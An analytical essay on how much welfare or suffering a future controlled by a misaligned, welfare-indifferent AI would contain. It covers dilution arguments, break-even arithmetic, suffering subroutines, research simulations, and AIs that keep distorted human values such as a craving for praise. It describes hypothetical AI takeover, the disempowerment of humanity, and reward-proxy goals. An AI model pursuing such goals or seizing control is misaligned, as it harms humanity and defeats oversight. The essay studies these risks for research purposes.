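# Whether a future controlled by an AI indifferent to welfare would contain value that anyone made on purpose

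## The dilution argument and what it assumes

People who compare possible long-run futures often set aside accidental suffering because they expect deliberately created happiness or suffering to be much larger. That is a reasonable thing to expect if humanity's descendants colonize space, but less so if the colonizer is an AI with goals unrelated to anyone's welfare.

A welfare-indifferent AI is one whose final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, give no weight to how well or badly any being's life goes. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, say it would have no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as humans have none to paperclips. It would use up whatever living things depend on, and if running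 minds that can feel helped it make paperclips, it would run them regardless of what they felt.

Whatever those minds felt would be byproduct welfare, meaning happiness or suffering that arises as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, uses Tobias Baumann's terms for suffering, calling it "incidental" when it emerges as a byproduct and "agential" when someone inflicts it intentionally. Value or disvalue is deliberately optimized when an agent spends resources to bring about good or bad outcomes for beings. The purest imagined forms are hedonium, the universe's resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and dolorium, the equivalent for pain. Carl Shulman introduced both words in a 2012 essay, according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry.

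### How deliberate happiness could swamp the accidents

The dilution argument is that byproduct suffering is negligible because deliberately optimized value or disvalue in the same future is far larger. Brauner and Grosse-Holz set it out in some detail. An advanced civilization will probably make minds as tools, such as robots that do tasks, simulated subjects for experiments, and characters in entertainment. If digital minds can feel, these tools could far outnumber their makers, so their welfare might seem to determine whether the future is good.

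But a designer shapes a tool for its task, so the tool feels whatever is efficient for that task, and most of its resources do something other than produce feeling. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the human body as an example. It spends about 20% of its energy on the brain, only a fraction of that on conscious experience, and a still smaller fraction on experience at its peak. Someone who builds a mind for the sake of its experience can leave out the rest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such a mind might produce orders of magnitude more conscious experience per unit of resources. If so, a small share of resources spent on these optimized minds would outweigh a large share spent on tools, and the optimized minds would largely determine the value of the future, even if most agents ignored what their tools felt.

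The same reasoning applies to wild animals. Suppose that people settle the galaxies and some of them want wilderness there, with the starvation and parasites that come with it. For that suffering to dominate the total, a large part of the universe's resources would have to go to wilderness, and people could not use those planets for themselves and their descendants. On Earth, people have mostly given up nature when it competed with other things they wanted. The settled regions would also be designed for flourishing, while the suffering in an ecosystem is only incidental. Even without hedonium, galaxies full of roughly human minds, in bodies that waste less energy, would probably be enough to outweigh the suffering.

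A civilization that stopped to make happy lives could lose the race for the stars to one that only expands, but Shulman argued in 2012 that planning to make them later would be only a tiny handicap. A self-replicating space probe has to carry an AI, star charts and extensive technical knowledge anyway. Adding a directive to eventually produce welfare might increase the data by one part in a billion. Engines, fuel and shielding weigh far more than memory, so the loss of speed might be one part in a trillion, which would leave the probe a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. That gap would eventually grow large enough to matter in an endless universe, but cosmic expansion limits the reachable universe, meaning the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could get to before meeting a cosmic horizon or another civilization. The benevolent civilization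 can therefore expand at nearly full speed until there is nothing left to claim, and only then use its resources to create good lives. Error-correcting codes would protect the directive from mutation along the way.

### Somebody has to want it

The probe calculation is persuasive that a directive would take few resources to include, but it leaves open who would write it. A paperclip maximizer could include one about welfare using a billionth of its storage, but it has no reason to. The wilderness case likewise assumes a superintelligence that already serves human wishes, so galaxies of flourishing people are already possible before the question of animals comes up. If no agent both holds resources and wants somebody to be well off, the optimized share of value falls to zero, however efficient optimized minds would have been.

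Brauner and Grosse-Holz classify the preferences of future agents as parallel, opposed, or orthogonal to those that people today would have after careful reflection. Orthogonal preferences are for things about which those people would be neutral. If future agents are orthogonal to altruism, they write, few minds optimized for value or disvalue will exist. They are optimistic because they expect many more agents to share altruistic aims than to oppose them. That may well be right about human descendants, but it is no reason for optimism about a future in which the only agent with significant influence is orthogonal.

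The argument is not rescued by how little benevolence would require either. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that leaving Earth its sunlight would take about 4.5 parts in ten billion of a superintelligence's income, and compares this to asking a man worth $170 billion for $77. An agent that places no value on the result will refuse to give up even the smallest amount unless somebody gives it another reason to.

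*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns against inferring that likely futures are worthless from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars because people there are trying to. The warning is fair for civilizations in which some people aim at the good, but it no longer applies where nobody is trying to make good lives and any welfare has to arise by accident.

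Someone who counts only suffering can also make a dilution argument, with dolorium in place of hedonium. In this version, accidental misery hardly matters next to misery that someone deliberately maximizes. The argument has the same gap, because a paperclip maximizer on its own has no more reason to maximize misery than to maximize bliss.

It is not obvious how much value to assign to a future controlled by an AI indifferent to welfare. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) groups misaligned AI takeover with human extinction as outcomes of roughly zero value, and contrasts avoiding both with improving the futures in which humanity survives. Forethought treats takeover similarly, and extends the label of existential catastrophe to a case where the AI keeps some humans alive, as people keep giant pandas, in a future otherwise close to worthless. Zero is a reasonable first guess for extinction,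 at least if no other civilization takes humanity's place, but a takeover leaves the AI in control. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's series, argues that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization of its own. Some of what happens in that civilization may be consciously experienced, so an estimate of roughly zero has to come from adding up the good and bad in it.

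### The balance and the break-even share

The sum has three terms:

balance = (byproduct share × its average welfare) + (optimized share × its welfare) − (share spent on harm × its intensity)

Each share is a fraction of all computation, which stands in here for matter and energy. Computation that nobody experiences adds no value. The average welfare of byproduct minds can be negative or positive, depending on whether they mostly suffer or enjoy themselves. For designed digital minds, nobody knows whether to expect a negative or positive average.

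Leave harm aside for a moment. Optimized value equals byproduct welfare in size when

optimized share × its welfare = byproduct share × average byproduct welfare (ignoring its sign).

Dividing both sides by the welfare of the optimized minds gives the break-even share, the share of resources that must go to deliberately optimized value for it to match the byproducts:

break-even share = byproduct share ÷ intensity ratio,

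where the intensity ratio is how many times more welfare an optimized mind yields, per unit of computation, than a byproduct mind does.

If byproduct minds use 1% of computation and optimized minds are 1,000 times as intense, the break-even share is 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. If the AI set aside a billionth of its resources for the surviving humans, and they used all of it for optimized value, they would fall short of break-even by a factor of 10,000. Devoting 1% of resources to optimized value would exceed break-even by a factor of 1,000. Nobody has measured either input, so the example shows only how the quantities depend on one another.

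Varying the inputs still shows which ones matter. With an intensity ratio of 10 instead of 1,000, the 1% share would outweigh the byproducts by a factor of only 10. Even if the ratio for hedonium were a million, the one-billionth reserve would be 10 times too small to match them. The reserve could match them if the byproduct share were low enough. If the ratio stayed at 1,000 and only one part in 100,000 of the AI's computation involved feeling, the break-even share would drop to one in a hundred million, and the reserve would still be 10 times too small. At one part in a million, the reserve would equal the break-even share.

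Forethought also uses a figure of 1,000. It asks whether the most efficient uses of resources produce more than a thousand times as much value as the average of the other likely uses that produce any, and it remains agnostic. This compares better and worse ways of making good things, so it bears only indirectly on byproduct suffering. In favor of a large ratio, more than half the respondents in a preliminary survey rated the most intense experience of their lives at least twice as intense as the second most intense, which hints at a long upper tail. Against it, the felt strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Intuitions about gambles also point to a modest ratio. Few people would give up ten years as good as the best moments they have known for a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years of the best possible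 experience and otherwise ten years of nothing much. But evolution never selected humans for wellbeing, so the real peaks may lie well beyond anything a person today can imagine when answering. I think this last consideration is the strongest, but it is also the hardest to quantify.

Deliberate harm enters the calculation in the same way as deliberate good, but with the opposite sign. Shulman argued in a 2012 essay that optimized pleasure and optimized pain would be equally energy-efficient. If so, an agent that used 1 part in 100,000 of its resources for harm would double the break-even share in the example, because each unit of deliberate harm would cancel a unit of deliberate good before the byproducts were counted.

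Knutsson (2017) doubts, in a reply to that essay, that the claim has a clear meaning. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, and observes that nobody could answer without knowing what one unit of each would be. Pleasure and pain have the same problem, and the usual candidate for a unit, the smallest difference a subject can notice, is very unclear for hardware that does not exist yet. He adds that machines for producing pain might take fewer resources to design than machines for producing pleasure, even if both ran equally well afterwards. The objection is a good one, but it applies to the dilution argument at least as much as to its critics, because anyone who calls byproduct suffering negligible has already put it on a common scale with optimized happiness.

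### Extra weight on suffering

The arithmetic so far assumes a total view, on which the value of a future is the sum of everyone's welfare and a unit of suffering cancels a unit of happiness. Many people give suffering more weight. Knutsson describes the mildest version of this view, weak negative utilitarianism, on which pleasure and pain both count but pain counts for more. If byproduct minds suffer, the extra weight multiplies the break-even share.

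After allowing for moral uncertainty, MacAskill puts his own weight at around 4 to 10. In the example, that raises the break-even share from 1 in 100,000 to between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 10,000. A 1% optimized share is still 250 times the break-even share at a weight of 4, and 100 times at a weight of 10. The weight would have to be 1,000 for 1% to only break even. The one-billionth reserve was already too small, and is now 40,000 to 100,000 times smaller than the break-even share. Moderate disagreement about ethics therefore changes the result much less than disagreement about who holds what share.

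The Center for Reducing Suffering discusses accounts, some of them Epicurean, on which no pleasure can improve on perfect contentment. On those accounts, optimized happiness has no positive value that could offset anything bad, so no break-even share exists.

A cap on goodness has a similar effect. Suppose that a hundred billion wonderfully happy people already come close to the most value a future can have, while suffering keeps getting worse the more of it there is. Further happy galaxies then add almost nothing, but byproduct suffering keeps adding up. Forethought calculates that if all of the roughly 10^22 star systems in reach could be used to make things bad, any chance of that above one in 10^22 would give humanity's survival negative expected value. Forethought treats this as an objection to using capped views to justify a focus on survival. Anyone who accepts such a view also has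 a reason to stop treating accidental suffering as negligible.

### Within one future and across futures

People tend to confuse two questions here. One is whether the byproducts in a single future outweigh any optimized value that exists alongside them. The other is how the byproducts of an indifferent future compare with the optimized value that other possible futures would contain.

Dilution within the future fails under a paperclip maximizer with no one else around, because there are no optimized minds to outweigh the byproducts. If its byproduct minds suffer, the balance is negative. Dilution across futures can still hold. With the same illustrative inputs, and each unit of byproduct computation scored at −1, the indifferent future scores −0.01. A future that spent everything on optimized minds would score +1,000, which is 100,000 times as large in magnitude.

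Lower expectations for humanity do not change this much. MacAskill illustrates his case with an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future only a tenth as good as the best feasible one. If the best feasible future is the all-optimized one, survival contributes 0.8 × 100, or 80. If the remaining 20% is all takeover, takeover contributes −0.002. The ratio is 40,000 to 1, or 4,000 to 1 if suffering gets ten times the weight. "Roughly zero" is then a fair description of takeover if it means "small next to what was lost". In absolute terms, 1% of the computation that 10^22 star systems could support would still be 10^20 systems' worth of minds in distress.

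Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their overall verdict on the comparison across futures. They expect the rather good futures to contain more net value than the rather bad ones contain net disvalue, because agents in the bad ones spend very little on deliberately making anything terrible. They do not claim that most futures will be good. Their made-up scores show how much this verdict depends on one's ethics. On a balanced view, space colonization scores −5 if the agents are indifferent and +100 if they are good. On a view focused on preventing disvalue, the scores are −100 and −10. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is +47.5 on the balanced view and −55 on the disvalue-focused view, where even the good futures score below zero and so add no net value to offset the bad ones.

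Which comparison to use depends on the decision. Someone deciding how hard to work on preventing takeover needs to compare different futures, and in that comparison the lost value will usually far outweigh the byproducts unless suffering gets enormous weight. Someone who can affect only what happens after a takeover, by changing what kinds of minds the AI would run or whether anyone else keeps a share, needs to compare outcomes within that future. That person can ignore the happiness that other futures would have contained, because nothing they do will change it.

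## An AI with one simple goal and no one else around

Suppose a paperclip maximizer takes over Earth and then the rest of the reachable universe. It keeps no humans and meets no other civilization, so it has nobody to trade with or threaten. Nobody in this future is trying to make any life go well or badly, so any good or bad lives would be byproducts of the AI's pursuit of paperclips. If no mind that can feel ever runs, the balance of good and bad is zero, as it would be in an empty universe.

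In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2011) thinks the familiar picture of galaxies full of steel wire, with no experience anywhere, leaves out most of the work the AI would have to do. A machine too narrow to do science would have a hard time wiping out humanity. A machine capable of that would go on to do research and run experiments on creatures that can feel. It would also need robots for its mines, energy collectors and factories, and something like scientists and engineers to design them.

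### From the first mine to the last paperclip

The AI first has to gather matter and energy. Signals take years to travel between stars, so a central mind can't steer a mine in another system. Whatever runs the mine has to deal with a broken drill or an unexpected asteroid by itself. It might be a copy of the AI or a simpler agent that the AI designed for the job. Either way, self-replicating probes would carry one design to billions of places, so either every copy can feel pain or none can. The byproduct share at this stage may therefore depend on a few early engineering choices.

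The AI would make those choices in a hurry, because cosmic expansion keeps carrying matter out of reach. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that even an AI devoted to maximizing happiness might launch colonization robots that suffer, if designs that suffered less took longer to develop. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10^14 potential lives are lost with each second of delay. A paperclip maximizer would lose paperclips by waiting, and it wouldn't care whether its robots suffered.

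Expansion would also end some suffering, since the AI would destroy wild animals along with everything else. Tomasik doubts that this could make a paperclip maximizer good news for someone who wants less suffering, because life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. An AI that collected all of the Sun's output would have roughly two billion times as much energy as reaches the biosphere. If it used a billionth of that energy on minds that suffered as much per unit of energy as wild animals do, it would produce about twice the suffering it had ended. There may be no animals around most other stars, so expanding there would not end any suffering.

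The AI's research could also create a different kind of mind. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, studies their psychology, and then deletes them. They also describe one that simulates the evolutionary history of life on Earth, partly to estimate how often life produces a spacefaring civilization and whether the AI should expect to encounter one. Such a simulation could repeat all the wild-animal suffering in that history. Tomasik adds simulations of evolution on other kinds of planets and of organisms that never existed. Most of the animals in these simulations would die in pain soon after birth.

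The AI might simulate aliens even in a scenario that contains none, because it can't know in advance that it will meet nobody. Until it has explored everything it can reach, a rival is one of the few things that could greatly reduce the number of paperclips it makes, so it has a reason to study how rivals might arise. It has less reason to simulate humans, because their psychology matters a great deal while they can still resist but much less once they are gone.

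The last stage, turning matter into paperclips, probably involves the fewest minds. Paperclips feel nothing, and every computer the AI keeps running is material it could have turned into paperclips. Once it has found the best factory design and stopped learning anything useful, it should dismantle its laboratories and most of its workers, keeping only what maintenance requires. Byproduct minds would then exist mostly during the building phase, which could last billions of years and still use a very small part of the available energy.

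A different simple goal could change this. An AI whose goal was to compute digits of pi would keep computing as long as it had power, but the arithmetic itself seems unlikely to involve suffering. Tomasik thinks AIs that aim to minimize something, such as cancer or death, might cause less suffering than AIs that aim to maximize something.

### Whether the workers would have to feel

Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence might build worker robots, or software agents with no bodies, to feel pain if that were the most efficient way to make them useful. Something like pain occurs across a wide variety of species, and a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that at least all vertebrates should count as capable of it. Since natural selection arrived at pain, Sotala and Gloor suggest it may be the simplest way to guide behavior. Humans also evolved empathy, which sometimes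 restrains them from using others this way, but an AI with no equals would have no comparable reason to develop it.

The argument's weak step is the inference from "evolution found it" to "it is the simplest solution." Natural selection makes small changes to what animals already have, and it has only worked with living tissue. Aircraft designers, for example, found something that suited their purposes better than the flapping wings of birds. An AI that could redesign its workers from scratch might get the same behavior from a damage sensor, a planning routine and a rule about when to retreat.

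The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) is a conversation Tomasik wrote between himself and a skeptic called Alice. Alice says that animals compete, but every process inside an AI serves the same goal. She argues that competition between these processes wastes energy, so any sufficiently capable designer would replace it with something orderly and unfeeling. Tomasik answers that evolutionary algorithms are widely useful and that engineers can't always replace them. He cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that brains, like economies, may work badly under central planning. He also doubts that suffering requires competition, so removing competition might not prevent it.

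Both sides agree that the AI would choose whatever used the fewest resources, but they disagree about whether feeling is a separate part that could be removed. If feeling is an extra that uses energy and does nothing, a paperclip maximizer will remove it. If feeling simply is a certain kind of learning or attention, the AI could not save resources by switching to an unfeeling version, and it would get the suffering along with the function.

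### Which algorithms can suffer

The number of minds at stake depends heavily on what it takes to have a mind. The dialogue considers global workspace theory, a leading account of consciousness. On this theory, many unconscious processes in the brain interpret incoming sensations in parallel and form competing coalitions. The winning coalition broadcasts its message to the whole brain, and being conscious of something is this broadcast. The brain then updates its memories and chooses an action, and the cycle repeats about ten times a second.

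Tomasik points out that many things work this way. Reporters compete to get stories on the air, and the audience changes its behavior in response. A stock exchange broadcasts a price to thousands of trading programs, which store it and act on it. An AI trying to make progress in physics might set up several research teams, let them compete for computing power as scientists compete for grants, and circulate the best results. Each team might contain smaller teams, down to quite simple workers. If this kind of broadcasting is enough for consciousness, an AI's civilization could be full of consciousness at every level.

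It may well not be enough. Stan Franklin, who worked on a software model of the theory, thought an early version was functionally conscious but didn't feel anything. Tomasik rejects that distinction. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed four conditions for suffering: a system must be conscious, experience the suffering as its own, be in a state that feels bad, and be unable to doubt that it is in that state. Tomasik finds these too narrow, since someone with depression may feel that the whole world is bad without thinking "this is my suffering". He would extend some concern even to systems that merely follow fixed rules for avoiding things. Sotala and Gloor leave the matter open, but note that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to run vast numbers of them by accident.

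A generous standard does not necessarily make the future worse. It raises the byproduct share, perhaps to nearly all computation, but it also lowers how much the average mind matters, because most of the additional minds would be extremely simple. Tomasik holds that consciousness comes in degrees and that the degree matters enormously. When Alice asks whether he really thinks stock exchanges are conscious, he says he doesn't know. If a thermostat-like routine has a trillionth of a mouse's capacity to suffer, a trillion of them would match the mouse. On a strict standard, the AI might run far fewer minds that matter, but each would matter much more. Nobody can currently say which standard yields the larger total.

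### The case that nobody would be home

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, gave rough odds for what would happen if misaligned AI took control. He considered a universe with little or no conscious experience nine times as likely as one that has a great deal of it and is no worse than an empty universe. He gave every other outcome, including those worse than an empty universe, less than 0.5%. He called the numbers unstable and off-the-cuff.

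His reason is that consciousness seems to him a fairly contingent product of human evolutionary history. To separate consciousness from intelligence, he imagines a time machine that tries random actions and resets the world until the universe is full of paperclips. It would be an extraordinarily powerful optimizer without thinking at all. This shows that optimization doesn't in principle require experience. It is much weaker evidence about machines people could build, which can't search by resetting the universe and have to model the world, notice mistakes and plan.

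Soares's other example is a stronger objection to the argument from animal pain. He imagines that what mattered morally was people's habit of silently saying "I sneezed" after sneezing. Dogs sneeze for the same ancestral reasons as people, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they say the words. Similarly, an animal or a robot might pull away from damage without the further inner step that makes pain matter. If pulling away provides all the benefit, the usefulness of pain gives no reason to expect a machine to feel it. Soares suspects that the feeling in humans depends on at least one clumsy shortcut in how the brain represents itself, and that few AIs would share it. He gives a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs would be conscious.

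That estimate covers the AIs themselves and is less reassuring about what they might simulate. An accurate model of Earth's animals would reproduce whatever accidents of history made those animals conscious. The AI could avoid this by using coarser models, as a meteorologist forecasts rain without tracking every molecule, and these would often take less computation. But Tomasik thinks some detailed results would be hard to get without computing the process in detail. If Soares is right about consciousness, any byproduct welfare would be mainly in simulations rather than in the workers.

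If consciousness is more common than Soares expects, the risk of a future worse than an empty universe could also be higher. His odds imply that a populated universe is at least ten times as likely to be no worse than an empty one as it is to be worse. Yet his argument that consciousness is rare has no bearing on whether conscious workers would be happy. Suppose the chance of abundant experience were 50% instead of 10%, and suffering were as likely to predominate as happiness. The chance of a future worse than an empty universe would then be 25%, compared with Soares's estimate of below 1%. Soares himself is more hopeful, saying that if consciousness turned out to be very common, he could see more worlds in which misaligned AI produced good outcomes.

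### Workers who enjoy it

Sotala and Gloor give a reason to expect the suffering to predominate, based on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's proposal that negative and positive emotions have different functions. Fear, anger and disgust each prompt a specific response, such as running away. Joy prompts play and exploration, which over time build a creature's skills, friendships and physical resources. An AI running a command economy would have reason to make its workers respond correctly to trouble, but it might not have reason to let them accumulate resources of their own. It could therefore give them negative emotions without positive ones, producing a world with a good deal of fear and almost no joy.

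This depends on Fredrickson's hypothesis applying to machines as well as humans, and it gives the AI a rather narrow interest in its workers. Exploration is useful to miners and researchers, including ones that own nothing. Tomasik expects worker minds to be quite different from the ones Sotala and Gloor describe. Humans dislike exertion because their ancestors needed to save energy. A robot built for one task would presumably want to do that task and enjoy working at it as hard as possible. It might find it mildly unpleasant to waste its battery on something pointless. Carl Shulman likewise objected to the phrase "suffering subroutines". He told Tomasik that there can be happy ones too, and that he would rather call them "sentient subroutines".

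Pleasure alone could also motivate a mind. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, calls this "gradients of bliss", where the mind always feels good and acts to feel better. The opposite design would keep the mind in constant discomfort and reward it with moments of relief. Tomasik thinks the two designs might accomplish roughly the same work.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, gives this some support. Take an agent whose task never ends, and suppose it values a reward one step away at a fraction γ of the same reward now. Adding a constant c to every reward increases the value of every plan by the same amount:

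c + γc + γ²c + … = c ÷ (1 − γ).

A worker's rewards could run from 1 to 10 or from −10 to −1 without changing how its plans rank, so a worker that always picks the best plan would act the same either way. If feeling good or bad depends on where those numbers lie, which nobody has established, then its behavior would not show whether it was happy. A designer who cared only about behavior would have no reason to prefer either range. Actual learning methods can be sensitive to the starting point, so one range might train faster, but it could be either one.

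Guesses from economics also don't settle whether workers' welfare would be positive or negative. Bostrom warns that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects that emulations of human brains would spend most of their time working and be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor correctly reply that Hanson's result requires economic pressure and wellbeing to coincide. Bostrom's worry rests on the opposite assumption, that they conflict.

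The evidence points more clearly to suffering for simulated animals. Their minds would copy evolved ones, including the proportions of pleasure and pain, and most would die young. Sotala and Gloor report from reviews of the psychology that even in humans, bad events have more effect than good ones, and the benefits of a marriage or a new job fade more completely than the harm of a disability or a divorce. An indifferent AI could therefore run contented miners and miserable simulated mice at the same time. The balance would depend on how much computation it gave to each.

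The AI's own experience, if it has any, also counts. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* describes a civilization of conscious paperclip maximizers who get satisfaction from making paperclips. Humans get satisfaction from luxury wristwatches, and wanting one hardly seems nobler than wanting a paperclip. The same essay suggests that sufficiently complex minds may be conscious as a matter of course, which is close to the opposite of Soares's view. Any satisfaction the AI felt would count as byproduct happiness. Whether getting what it wants would be good for the AI even without any pleasure is a separate question. One satisfied central mind might add little, but if the AI spread by copying itself, there would be many satisfied minds.

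### Much worse than nothing, and still negligible

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in a post which unaligned AIs humanity should be content to leave in charge of the universe. One commenter suggested studying consciousness to better estimate how much experience different futures would contain and whether it would be good or bad. Someone, evidently Christiano, replied that the AI's preferences matter far more than its experience. According to the reply, even if the AI wanted a certain kind of object to exist, and those objects turned out to be conscious and have good lives, there probably wouldn't be a morally relevant amount of good experience, because "no one is optimizing for it."

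Another commenter on the same post said that paperclip maximizers were not really that bad, since human civilization would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that a paperclip maximizer could be "much, much worse" than extinction in a nuclear war, depending on how suffering subroutines and acausal trade work. Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate, in which each does its part because it predicts or infers that the other will. This section assumes no trade of any kind, so Kokotajlo's objection here depends only on the subroutines.

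Christiano and Kokotajlo can both be right, because they are making different comparisons. Christiano compares accidental happiness and suffering with what somebody could have made on purpose, and his reply is a good reason to think the accidental kind will fall far short. Kokotajlo compares the AI's future with extinction. Neither future contains any optimized value, so they differ in value only by the happiness and suffering that arise by accident in the AI's future.

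The accidents could also be enormous in absolute terms. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds, which makes 10^47 across 10^22 star systems. If the AI used one part in 10^30 of that capacity for minds that can feel, there would be 10^17 of them, or nearly a million for every human who has ever lived. If Soares is right and the AI has no need for detailed simulations either, there might be no such minds.

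The total welfare of the minds such an AI creates could be positive or negative. Suppose the AI gives one part in a million of its computation to workers with mildly pleasant lives, scored at +1 per unit of computation, and one part in ten million to simulated animals in severe distress, scored at −10. The two cancel out. With half as many simulated animals, the future would be better than an empty one, and with twice as many it would be worse.

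Even if total welfare in the AI's future were negative, a human future might not contain less suffering. Sotala and Gloor think that an indifferent AI's workers could suffer vastly more than the population of an advanced human civilization, where people would have some interest in helping one another. Tomasik is less sure. He gives about a 70% chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness or any compromises between value systems. People might spread wildlife to other planets, simulate nature because they find it beautiful, or keep simulated pets, and the minds they simulated would tend to resemble their own. A paperclip maximizer would have no fondness for wilderness or pets, but it would also have no compassion. Tomasik expects that some such AIs would cause significantly more suffering than an AI with humane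 goals, and that others would cause less.

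## An AI that kept distorted pieces of human values

AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of human writing and then on people's ratings of the models' answers. An AI that took over might therefore have retained values, meaning traces of human concerns kept from this training, possibly in distorted form. If it cared even a little about welfare, it might make some good lives on purpose, and those could outweigh the byproducts.

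In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect an AI to keep traces of human values. A language model has to learn what people mean by "helpfulness" or "honesty" very early in training, so it already has these concepts when later training shapes its motivations. By contrast, natural selection couldn't make humans want to maximize their reproductive fitness, because until recently no human had that concept. But an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, as a con artist understands honesty. Carlsmith finds it plausible that today's models have a mix of alien drives that happen to produce good behavior in familiar situations.

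### What the leftovers would build

An AI might really care about welfare, as one goal among several. It might spend 99% of its resources on paperclips and 1% on the happiest minds it can design. In the running example, optimized minds score 1,000 per unit of computation, while byproduct minds use 1% of computation and score −1 per unit. If so, the happy minds would add 10 and the byproduct minds would subtract 0.01. The AI would waste nearly all of its potential, but its future would still be far better than an empty universe.

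Training might instead make an AI care about something that merely went along with welfare. People give high ratings to answers that please them, so an AI might come to want humans who sound pleased. A reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects roughly this if any human-related goals survive in an AI that takes over. The reader gave an admittedly made-up 99% chance that such an AI would create something like "low fidelity" simulated humans who tell it "amazing work" all day long.

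An AI with that goal would want the praise and ignore what the simulated people felt, so their welfare would be a byproduct. There could be far more of it than in a paperclip maximizer's future, though, because the AI's main project would be making these people. If all of its computation ran crude minds that scored 1 or −1, the total would be a hundred times as large as in the running example, and the break-even share would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A total near zero seems more likely, because the AI may be satisfied by admirers that are little more than a face and a recorded sentence, and if it wants as many as possible, it has a strong reason to leave out everything else. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who wrote the notes, thinks that proxies from training could lead to "somewhat net negative universes", though probably much less bad than one that somebody had optimized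 for suffering.

An AI could keep human tastes that have nothing to do with welfare, such as a liking for elegant proofs, working software or cathedrals. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI with every human value except concern for subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. That future would look much more impressive than one full of paperclips, but only minds created as a byproduct would feel anything, so the balance of welfare could be the same. By contrast, an AI that wanted forests on a billion planets, and didn't care what happened to the animals in them, would fill those planets with wild-animal suffering.

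The worst outcome could be a near miss, in which the AI keeps most of what makes a life valuable but gets something essential wrong. It might learn from novels and biographies that the best lives are intense and full of struggle, but not that people should mostly enjoy living them. It would then design minds to feel deeply, whether or not the feelings were pleasant. The usual reason to expect faint byproduct suffering, that designers devote few resources to what a tool feels, would no longer apply. If 1% of computation went to minds that were as intense as optimized ones but in pain, they would score −10, a thousand times the byproduct suffering in the running example.

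A model from Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) helps to show why an AI with almost the right values could be dangerous, although Forethought uses it to make a different point. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each between 0 and 1. With five independent factors drawn at random, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future is worth only about 0.03, because one low factor makes the whole product low. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this leaves out futures with negative value. If one factor, the pleasantness of experience, can run from −1 to 1, then four factors at 0.9 and pleasantness at −0.9 give a future worth about −0.59. In this version of the model, an AI that got everything wrong would produce a future worth near zero, which is better than the result of getting only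 pleasantness wrong.

Yudkowsky no longer expects an AI to end up with values close to human ones. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current methods are too poor to produce an AI that cares about love, fun and novelty but not music and freedom. He expects goals that look partly right in training but are best satisfied by something entirely different. If that's correct, there is less reason to hope for good outcomes from retained human values, or to fear bad ones.

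### How a small error could lose almost everything

*Value is Fragile* is the best-known argument that partly human values would not help much. Yudkowsky claims that a future without a detailed, reliable inheritance from human morals will contain "almost nothing of worth". An AI that lacked only boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. An AI that wanted the right feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, might feel that it had helped a friend without having any friends. Nothing outside the AI would correct these mistakes, because good things come about when an agent that values them acts to create them, and no such agent would be left.

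In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind this, called "extremal Goodhart". Two similar goals usually recommend similar actions when the options are ordinary. But a powerful optimizer searches a much larger set of options, and the one that best serves a slightly wrong goal may serve the right goal no better than a random option would. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area share stops for a while, then end on opposite sides of the region. Likewise, utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. But if each group took its principles to the extreme, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers might spend all their time singing hymns inside giant jeweled cubes.

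How much value the optimizer loses depends on what kind of error it makes. Let

score = true value + error,

where the AI maximizes the score. Suppose that true value and error are independent, average zero, and follow bell curves of the same width. Among outcomes with a score of s, the average true value is then s ÷ 2. The harder the AI pushes, the more true value it produces. Because the score varies √2 times as widely as true value does, the AI gets √2 ÷ 2, or about 71%, of the true value that an equally hard search with the right goal would find. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the average true value falls back toward zero. Fragility follows in the second case and not in the first. Carlsmith says that the argument needs a much better account of when the correlation breaks down.

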